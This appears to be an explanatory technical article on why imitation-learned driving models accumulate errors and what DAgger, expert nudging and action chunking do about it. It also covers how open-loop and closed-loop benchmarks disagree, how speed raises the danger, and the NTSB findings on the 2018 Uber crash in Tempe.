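The theorem covers every learning method that works only from recorded expert behaviour, including methods that are given the criteria the imitator will be scored on. But it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that keeping a car in its lane is one of the worst cases. It also assumes that the designers don't know how the system responds to actions. If they did, they could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Carmakers know very well how their cars respond to steering, though they know much less about how other drivers will respond to the car.

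The imitator must also be smooth and act only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show how dropping any one of these restrictions can help, using a simpler problem with a single quantity x:

next x = ρx + u or next x = −ρx + u

Here ρ is greater than 1, and the imitator isn't given the correct sign. An imitator that keeps track of time can alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx, and one of the two will bring x to zero. An imitator with memory can work out the sign from its last action and the result. An imitator that picks one of the two corrections at random at each step will probably apply the right one within a few steps, though a run of wrong choices makes the error much larger.

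In the experiments, a diffusion model did better than ordinary copying although the expert had only one right action. The randomness in diffusion models may therefore help even in such cases.

Ordinary copying also avoids exponential growth in errors if the expert's own runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that without such data, no imitator learning only from expert recordings can avoid this growth in some systems that are unstable when left alone. This holds even if the imitator has memory and no limit on how sharply it can react.

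### Why discrete actions are easier

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary copying can avoid even the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is already standard for networks that choose among discrete options. The penalty is the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to the expert's action, so the penalty is large when the model treated that action as very unlikely.

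Their proof measures error over whole drives instead of single steps. Let δ be the chance that the model and a deterministic expert disagree at any point during a drive. Until their first disagreement, both take the same actions and meet the same situations. δ is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so the shift from the expert's situations to the model's does not increase it.

Foster and colleagues then show that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For a fixed set of candidate models, the limit on δ doesn't depend on the length of the drive. A drive with a disagreement has at most T bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most Tδ, which grows only in proportion to T.

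This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which uses only e, the error rate per step. The same e can come from many mistakes in a few drives or a few mistakes in many drives. The second case is much more harmful if one mistake can ruin the rest of a drive, and δ distinguishes the two cases.

This result requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all networks do. The expert must also be deterministic. If its choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length. This matters for cars because human drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

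Continuous actions cause a more basic difficulty, because δ counts any difference as a disagreement. When the only options are left, straight and right, a model can learn to match an expert exactly. But if the expert steers by 3.127 degrees and the model by 3.126, they disagree, even though the difference is too small for a passenger to notice. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a model's average error can shrink towards zero with more data even though the model almost never matches the expert exactly. Engineers could round all steering angles to fixed steps, but the rounding error can then grow like any other error.

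Even with continuous actions, errors don't always grow exponentially. In one experiment by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions did not get worse relative to the expert over longer runs.

### Labelling the model's own mistakes

Pomerleau had to guess which wrong positions his van would get into. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, finds them by letting the model drive:

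1. An expert drives, and engineers train a model on the recordings.
2. The model drives, and the engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new model.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the model that performs best in a final check.

Early models can drive so badly that most of the situations they collect are useless. The expert can therefore share the driving at first, for instance choosing half the actions in one round and a quarter in the next.

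Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A model that only copied a human player kept falling off the track, and more laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the model almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the copying model often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

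In theory, DAgger reduces the expected penalty for the model's errors to about uTe, plus a constant. Here e is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected, and u is still the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert then takes over. The method therefore helps most when mistakes are easy to undo. If one mistake can cause a crash that no expert could prevent, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound. The guarantee is also weak if the network is too simple to fit all the expert's labels, because e then stays high.

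Someone has to label thousands of situations with the right steering angle, which is probably harder than driving because they cannot feel the car respond. The model also has to make mistakes, which is harmless in a game. On a public road, however, a safety driver would have to step in before the worst mistakes, which are the ones the model most needs labels for.

Foster and colleagues question whether such interaction is needed. They proved that, under their conditions, no interactive method can improve on ordinary copying with the logarithmic loss for every set of candidate models. This is compatible with the kart results, because the kart model used a simple linear formula on the pixel colours and almost certainly couldn't represent a human player. Foster and colleagues note that their result may not account for such mismatches.

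### Nudging the expert off course

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that engineers can often collect examples of recovery in a single round, without letting the model drive. In some runs, the expert drives normally. In the others, a computer adds a small random nudge to each action before the vehicle carries it out, and the recordings capture how the expert corrects for the nudges. Engineers then train the model once, on both kinds of run.

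The nudges lead to useful situations because they enter the system through the actions, as the model's own mistakes do. If the vehicle is very sensitive to steering errors in some direction, the nudges will also push it far in that direction and produce clear examples of recovery. In the example with two systems, a nudge to u would move p away from zero, and the expert's next action would show whether the right k is −1.2 or 0.95.

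Let σ be the size of the nudges. Under the conditions of their theorem, the total squared error in use is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × (squared error on the training runs)

so the growth is no longer exponential in T. Larger nudges make the bound smaller, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the expert are.

The recordings must contain the action the expert chose, without the nudge. In tests on a simulated two-legged runner, large nudges improved the imitator when engineers recorded the expert's intended actions and ruined it when they recorded the nudged ones. Some runs should also be free of nudges. Nudges can shift the average path away from the normal one, so a model trained only on nudged runs can have an error on the normal path that more nudged runs won't remove.

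With both details right, the method performed about as well as DAgger on the runner. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because the early models moved so badly that their runs provided little useful training data.

The method requires an expert who can recover from the nudges and a system that responds smoothly to them. A car stops responding smoothly when a wheel hits a kerb or the tyres lose their grip, so the guarantee doesn't cover those moments. Random nudges to the steering are also dangerous in traffic, which limits their size outside a simulator or test track. Pomerleau's shifted images avoided this danger because the van stayed in the middle of the road.

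### Committing to several actions at once

The third remedy, action chunking, changes how the model acts instead of what it trains on. The model observes the current situation, chooses its next several actions, and carries them all out before using its sensors again.

It may seem odd that a model could do better by reacting less often. But each reaction is a chance to make an existing error worse, and if the system is stable when left alone, errors shrink between reactions. Suppose the error shrinks by 10% at every step, but each new reaction from the model doubles it. If the model reacts at every step, the error is multiplied each time by

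2 × 0.9 = 1.8

If it reacts only once every ten steps, the error is multiplied over those ten steps by

2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70

so it shrinks by 30% instead of growing.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the model's error in use within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The proof also assumes that the model's planned actions would be stable in the version of the system it has implicitly learned. The chunks can be fairly short, because the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

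The model has to carry out the whole chunk to get this benefit. If it predicts ten actions but carries out only the first before predicting again, it is still reacting at every step. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while predicting further ahead made much less difference.

Chunking can do serious harm if the system isn't stable when left alone, as it did with the two-legged runner. A car with its steering wheel held still doesn't return to its lane either. If it points one degree off the direction of the road, it moves another 1.7 cm sideways for every metre it travels.

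Robot arms often avoid this problem with a fast low-level controller that moves the arm to whatever position the model has chosen. The model can then safely commit to several positions, though committing to several motor forces might be unsafe. The same idea should work in a car if the model chooses a path and the controller keeps the car on it, using an accurate estimate of the car's position.

Even then, the model can't respond to anything new during a chunk. At ten decisions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, and if a pedestrian steps out just after it begins, the model won't react until the next chunk. A car that used chunks of this length would need a separate system that could interrupt them and brake.

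## Do models that score well on recorded driving also drive well?

A good score on recorded driving only partly predicts good driving. The better open-loop tests, which use recordings, rank planners in roughly the right order, but planners that score around 90 out of 100 on recordings have failed half or more of their drives when they controlled the car. In an open-loop test, a planner's errors never take it into unfamiliar situations.

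### Close to the human path, then off the road

The simplest open-loop scores measure how far a planned path is from the one the human driver took. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared such a score with closed-loop driving in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Planners that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. All scores in the table are out of 100.

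| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replay a recording | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It gets no information about other road users, yet it had the best open-loop score of all the planners. IDM is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following the car ahead at a safe distance. PDM-Closed tests 15 variations of IDM in a short simulation and picks the best. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it drove off the road.

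*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage, because nuPlan's reactive cars follow a similar formula. Any such advantage can't explain much of the result, since IDM scored almost the same when the other cars replayed a recording.

### Twenty-five pairs out of 28

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, simulates each plan for four seconds instead of comparing it with the human's. It combines five marks, each between 0 and 1:

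(no collision) × (on the road) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The time-to-collision mark rewards keeping a safe margin. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however well it does on the rest.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. They gathered published results for 15 planners, eight of which had the necessary scores on both benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90. The same planner scored higher on both benchmarks in 25 of the 28 possible pairs. Distance from the human path was a much weaker predictor of the closed-loop score. Its correlation with that score was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect, and a correlation that weak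 among seven planners could easily arise by chance.

The correlation of 0.90 is high partly because the eight planners differ so much in quality. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, it is only 0.60, so NAVSIM is less useful for choosing between two good planners. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive also differ by about 5 points, and most of the published scores come from single runs.

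SafeDrive shows the clearest difference between the two rankings, coming third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision score of the eight planners, but it drives cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that small delays add up. A slightly slow car could miss a green light, fall further behind while it waits and eventually run out of time. The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for the collision score, on which all eight planners were already close to the maximum.

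An open-loop test can also include some of the planner's likely errors. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) prepare extra images in advance, from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and the positions nearest to where its first plan would have taken it count most toward its score. Across 83 planners, many of them variants of a few designs, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best test without the extra positions. NAVSIM's second version uses this method.

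### 433 reconstructed scenes

A planner can rank well and still drive badly. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven planners in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions and draws new camera images from wherever the car goes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m from the route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on progress. The table also gives results from HUGSIM, a similar simulator.

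| Planner | NAVSIM, out of 100 | AlpaSim, out of 1 | AlpaSim scenes with zero, of 433 | HUGSIM, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no score | 0.119 | 349 | 0.327 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 |
| garage, trained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 |
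| Lao Siji, trained in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 |

The three planners that scored about 90 or more on NAVSIM without training in AlpaSim scored between 0.19 and 0.35 in AlpaSim. DrivoR, which had the best NAVSIM score, failed half the AlpaSim scenes. The two planners that had trained in AlpaSim did far better there, but WA-JEPA matched them on HUGSIM, where neither of the two had trained.

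Before closed-loop training, every model left the road or the route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it hit the car ahead. This is the kind of failure one would expect from steering errors that build up.

Lao Siji began as openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep its lane and follow a car but can't turn at junctions. Gao and colleagues left its vision network alone and retrained 5% of its parameters. They first trained it on human recordings, including views from shifted positions, and gave it the route as an input. This cut the number of scenes that scored zero from 247 to 91. Then they used DAgger in the simulator, where a program with access to the map took the place of a human expert and calculated the paths back to the route. After five rounds, about 35 scenes still scored zero.

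The human recordings removed more failures overall, presumably because the original system could not follow a route at all. But training on the model's own mistakes removed about 60% of the remaining failures. Departures from the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions stayed at 15 because the corrections never included slowing down. More training on human recordings did not have the same effect. One version trained longer on them had the smallest distance from the human path among comparable versions, but it also added the most collisions and road departures.

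### The rules that set the speed

Lao Siji's result also depends on a few hand-written rules. The network plans a path, and a separate layer sets the speed along it. Ten times a second, the layer aims for the lowest of three speeds:

v = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead)

The first, v_set, comes from the car's initial speed and the network's plan. The second is the highest comfortable speed for the bend, √(a × r), where a is the permitted sideways acceleration and r is the bend's radius. If a is 3 m/s² and r is 12 m, this speed is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The third is the speed at which openpilot's existing controller would follow the vehicle ahead, based on the network's estimate of that vehicle's position and motion.

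Without the third limit, front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76 and the score fell by 0.15. When the network's plan went straight to the simulator's controller, with no speed layer, the score was 0.785 instead of 0.908, and the car spun in 32 scenes. A score of 0.785 is close to garage's 0.774, so Lao Siji's lead over garage comes from the rules.

Training the model on its own mistakes improved its score even without the rule layer, from 0.466 to 0.785. With the layer, the score rose from 0.766 to 0.908. These scores may be slightly too high, because Gao and colleagues used the same 433 scenes while developing the method. But an earlier version came third in a public challenge with hidden test scenes.

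### Four degrees at a junction

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how planners fail, using 269 turns from three simulators. On NAVSIM's turns, the plans of four models succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the same models completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time.

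Small errors in direction caused many of the failures. Three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed when the car was rotated 4° towards the model's weaker side as it entered the junction. Moving the car 5 cm sideways made almost no difference. In another test, the researchers corrected each plan by the car's error in direction, which was typically less than 2°. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 with corrections of the same size in random directions.

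Teaching a model to recover from such errors was less successful. After training on examples in which the car had been pushed off course, one model recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate disturbances, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without those examples. But it was no better at turns it drove without a disturbance. This may be because the disturbances didn't match the model's own errors.

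Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, report a similar weakness in lane changes. Their system uses a language model to reason about the scene and instruct a second model that drives. The system scored 90.71 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, but it could fail to recover safely after an early or aggressive lane change. They don't say how often this happened. They think it happened because the training data was mostly expert driving.

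Other measurements show that models create unfamiliar situations for themselves. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that SimLingo, one of the models in the Fail2Drive tests, comes much closer to colliding in closed loop than the vehicle in its training data did. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three planners with very similar open-loop errors. When one of them, UniAD, drove for itself, its prediction error rose well above its open-loop error as it predicted further ahead. Planning more often does not necessarily close that gap.

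### Plans that a car can't follow

A planner usually gives its path to the controller as a series of points. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that these points can be close to the human path and still be hard to follow. They studied VaVAM, a generative planner closely related to the diffusion planners, and found that 44% of its points broke limits on how sharply a car should turn, accelerate or brake. Its plans were typically closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (1.2 m away) than in drives it completed (2.0 m), perhaps partly because a drive that ends early has less time to drift from the recording.

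The researchers added a step that keeps the last point of each plan and smooths the points before it. This changed the average distance from the human path by only about 3 cm. On HUGSIM, however, it raised VaVAM's score from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100 and UniAD's from 26.8 to 32.4. Much of VaVAM's gain may reflect a smoother ride, because the score includes comfort. VaVAM's comfort mark rose from 14 to 97, while its collision mark rose only from 52 to 54.

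AlpaSim does not score comfort, but smoothing still raised VaVAM's score there from 11.0 to 24.5. Replacing the simulator's controller instead raised it to 32.8. A low closed-loop score can therefore come partly from a poor match between planner and controller.

### Faults in the closed-loop tests

In the AlpaSim tests, other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If the car sets off later than the human, it can be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have waited in real life, and if it arrives early, it can meet traffic the human never encountered. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the human's timing was known, Lao Siji was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes. Simulated traffic that does react can have the opposite fault. Dauner and colleagues describe nuPlan's reactive cars as unrealistically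 passive, which could hide crashes.

HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and some of them steer into the car being tested. According to *LaWanle*, the recorded human drive scores 0.88 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a recording can't swerve. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of ordinary driving. For example, WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, but WA-JEPA completes 68% of the turns and garage completes 51%.

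Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards a point on the route instead of following the model's steering. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames, which hides the drift that a closed-loop test should reveal. On ten routes, removing this feature cut UniAD's score from 53.42 to 19.76 but left another planner, VAD, at about 52. A program that used no sensor data and drove towards the route point at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.57.

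The route points also differed from those in the training data. For UniAD, they were typically about 65 m ahead instead of 5 m. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. Bench2Drive's separate comfort score was also flawed because it mostly measured how long a car stood still.

Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD used the controller that overrides steering. The fault hardly affects Wang and colleagues' correlation either. Leaving out UniAD, which came last on both benchmarks, lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.86.

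CARLA can also wait as long as a slow model needs to compute each decision. SteerVLA takes about 2.5 seconds per decision, yet it makes 20 decisions per simulated second, which is possible only if the simulation waits for it.

### Strange images or the model's own errors?

Images from a reconstructed scene may be out of distribution for a model trained on real ones. The four planners new to the AlpaSim simulator scored low in it, and *Lao Siji* acknowledges that their scores reflect this kind of mismatch as much as their ability.

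But the gap also appears without images. nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of other road users, yet PDM-Open had the best open-loop score and one of the worst closed-loop scores.

The planner garage offers the best comparison using images because it had trained on images from AlpaSim. At junctions in AlpaSim, its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it started from its own. It succeeded on at least 86% of turns on NAVSIM, 54% in AlpaSim and an average of 46% in the other two simulators. Driving for itself thus lowered its success rate by at least 32 percentage points, and moving to less familiar simulators lowered it by about 8 more, though the margins of error are wide.

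By contrast, for WA-JEPA and DrivoR, which never trained in AlpaSim, performance fell more between HUGSIM and AlpaSim than between NAVSIM and HUGSIM. WA-JEPA completed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim, while DrivoR completed 54% and 13%. Images explain only part of the difference between the simulators' results, because simulators also vary in camera setup, vehicle handling, route instructions and the difficulty of the turns. *LaWanle* reports that flaws in the images don't account for the failed turns it examined.

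No experiment has cleanly separated the two causes. For a model familiar with the simulator, accumulated errors and plans that the controller follows badly probably explain most of the gap. For a model new to the simulator, the mismatch can matter as much or more. Reconstructed images are a problem only in simulation, but a real car must still handle the results of its own steering.

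## What does speed add to the danger?

At higher speed, a car needs more road to stop, drifts further for the same steering error and hits harder. Its model also has to recognise hazards from further away, where they look smaller and are harder to identify, and it has less time to do so.

### Half a second late

A car that has to stop first covers some distance at full speed, while its software recognises the hazard and its brakes respond. It covers more while it slows down. If v is the speed, d the delay and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is

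v × d + v² / (2a)

Engineers have long used this formula with a human driver's reaction time as the delay. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) instead uses the time the perception software takes.

Suppose the delay before braking is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the car travels 5.6 m during the delay and 8.9 m while braking, for a total of 14.5 m. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), it travels 14.5 m during the delay and 60.3 m while braking, for a total of about 75 m. The speed is 2.6 times as high, but the braking distance is 6.8 times as long because it depends on the square of the speed. Kinetic energy also depends on the square of the speed, so the faster car has 6.8 times as much energy to lose in a crash.

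Now suppose that a hazard appears exactly one stopping distance ahead, and the model takes an extra half second to recognise it because it looks unfamiliar. The 65 mph car covers another 14.5 m before braking and has only 45.8 m left in which to slow down. It reaches the obstacle at

√(29.1² − 2 × 7 × 45.8) = 14.3 m/s

or about 32 mph. The same lapse at 25 mph ends in a collision at 20 mph, which may seem a surprisingly small difference. But the slower car is much less likely to be in this position, because it usually has far more than 14.5 m of warning. If both cars can recognise hazards 80 m ahead, the slower one can waste 5.9 seconds and still stop. The faster one can waste less than 0.2 seconds.

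A wet road or a heavy load increases the stopping distance. *R4D* (2022) gives an example in which it rises from 145 m to 183 m for a truck and to 278 m on a wet road. A planner that treats a wet road as dry would start braking much too late.

### A tenth of a degree

Steering errors also grow with the square of the speed. Suppose a model steers along a path with a constant curvature error k, so that the car's direction goes wrong by k radians for every metre it travels. After t seconds, the car has shifted sideways by about

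½ × k × v² × t²

Suppose an AI system driving a typical car on a straight road turns the front wheels slightly too far, by less than a tenth of a degree, so that the car follows a circle with a radius of 2 km. Over two seconds, the car moves 12 cm sideways at 25 mph and 84 cm at 65 mph. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 85 cm on each side, so at 65 mph it almost reaches the edge of the lane.

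Both cars would reach the edge of the lane after about 58 m, which takes the slower car 5.2 seconds and the faster one two seconds. The faster car therefore has fewer chances to correct the error, and if the model reacts badly to being off-centre, feedback can make the error grow even faster.

Steering has one advantage over braking at high speed, because the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. Moving 2 m sideways, accelerating at 7 m/s² first one way and then the other, takes about 1.1 seconds. In that time a car travels 12 m at 25 mph, where braking needs 9 m, and 31 m at 65 mph, where braking needs 60 m. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), on driverless race cars, similarly found that the detection distance needed for an evasive manoeuvre hardly increased above 200 km/h.

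However, a swerve this sharp uses most of the tyres' grip and needs empty space beside the obstacle. Learned models may also get it wrong. In the Fail2Drive tests, the better models' scores fell far more when they had to steer around something unfamiliar than when they only had to slow down for it.

### Six frames instead of 63

According to *A2RL Vmax* (2026), the best current methods for locating objects in three dimensions generally aim for high accuracy only within 50 to 80 m. Even with 80 m, a car at 65 mph needs the last 60 m for braking. If its sensor produces ten frames a second, the remaining 20 m allows six complete frames. In that time, the software must detect the object, identify it, predict its movement and choose a response, and the brakes must start to act. At 25 mph, there is time for 63 frames.

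Waiting for three detections in a row, a common way to avoid false alarms, uses only a small share of the available frames in town but half of them on a motorway.

Those frames also contain less information. The test truck in *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) carried 8-megapixel cameras. In one of their images, a person half a metre wide would be more than 130 pixels across at 14.5 m, but fewer than 30 at 75 m. Some of the models tested in the paper had to shrink the images to a third of their original width and height to save computation, which would leave the person at 75 m fewer than ten pixels across.

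Trucks need to detect objects from even further away. Ghilotti and colleagues estimate that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h takes 150 to 200 m to stop, and that a detection range of 80 m gives it only 2.4 seconds of warning. They trained existing detectors on motorway recordings with objects labelled up to 400 m away. A detector that used only cameras scored 35.5 out of 100 on objects within 50 m, and 0.3 on objects between 150 and 250 m away. Over the same distances, the score of a detector that combined cameras with lidar fell from 32.3 to 22.7.

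These detectors had trained on distant objects, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Many of them divide the surrounding area into a grid, so doubling the range requires four times as many cells of the same size. Larger cells save memory but blur small objects together. Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, avoid this trade-off partly by storing only the occupied parts of the scene. They say vehicles travelling above 100 km/h need a range of 250 m or more, which includes a margin for planning and for heavy vehicles.

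### Better answers that arrive later

A model that handles unfamiliar scenes better may also take longer to run, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that even a correct decision can be unsafe if it comes too late. At 65 mph, a car using the plain transformer from Mallak and Maalouf's tests would travel half a metre per decision. With pretrained features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, it would travel about 2 m. The extra distance seems well justified, because success in unfamiliar conditions was 29 percentage points higher. The BLIP-2 version added only another two points, but the car would travel 68 m per decision, almost its entire stopping distance.

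Engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model whose first version took 361 milliseconds to produce a path. A faster version took 48 milliseconds and scored slightly higher in closed-loop simulation. At 65 mph, a car would travel 1.4 m while the faster version produces a path, compared with 10.5 m for the first.

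Another approach is to run a large model less often than a small one. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language-based driving model that took 89 milliseconds per decision, in a simulator that requires a command every 50 milliseconds. The original system therefore ran the model at every second step and repeated the old command in between. In the new system, the large model updates a stored summary of the scene every 0.2 seconds, and a small network combines the latest summary with the newest image at every step.

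When the researchers ran this small network only at every second step, the car completed 82.1% of its routes on average. With a fresh command at every step, it completed 94.0% and ran a third fewer red lights. But it also hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the original system. The researchers say this is only partly because the new system got further and so met more traffic.

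General-purpose AI models are still much too slow for driving. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them on a real Toyota Corolla, which they drove around a 127 m course marked with cones at no more than 3.5 m/s (8 mph). The car could keep moving while a model was computing, and the models often failed because they acted on out-of-date images. Only GPT-6 Astra completed the course, on its second attempt, in about five minutes.

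### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had enough time to stop but did not. The car, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the system's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

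| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
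| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The radar first detected her from about 107 m away. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 38 m.

Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would normally follow their lane. By the time it detected an emergency, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed.

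The system then delayed braking for another second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very sudden increase in braking. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and gave the human operator time to take over, but no alarm prompted her to do so. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

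If the car had started braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency, and had reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² instantly, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber had also set the braking to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before impact, then looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

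The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which the Board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

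### What the classifier got wrong, and what people decided

The changing classification is the part of this crash that most resembles a machine-learning failure. A person walking beside a bicycle combines familiar things, and a learned classifier could well switch between labels for it. But models also make such mistakes on familiar inputs, so the switching alone doesn't show that the scene was out of distribution.

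Engineers chose how the system would respond to those mistakes, and they had it discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A system that kept those positions could have detected that something was moving into its lane without identifying it. The engineers also did not design the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators reported meeting such pedestrians routinely.

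Managers had removed other protections. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

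In Uber's simulation of its updated software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The update included both better classification and a memory that was kept when an object's label changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to increase four times as quickly and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

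### The danger of stopping for nothing

Uber had delayed braking because it was worried about false alarms, which was a reasonable concern even though the delay was dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though some of these crashes may have been unrelated to needless braking.

Suppose a car brakes for nothing, and the driver behind reacts r seconds later and then brakes equally hard. The gap between them shrinks by

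speed lost × r

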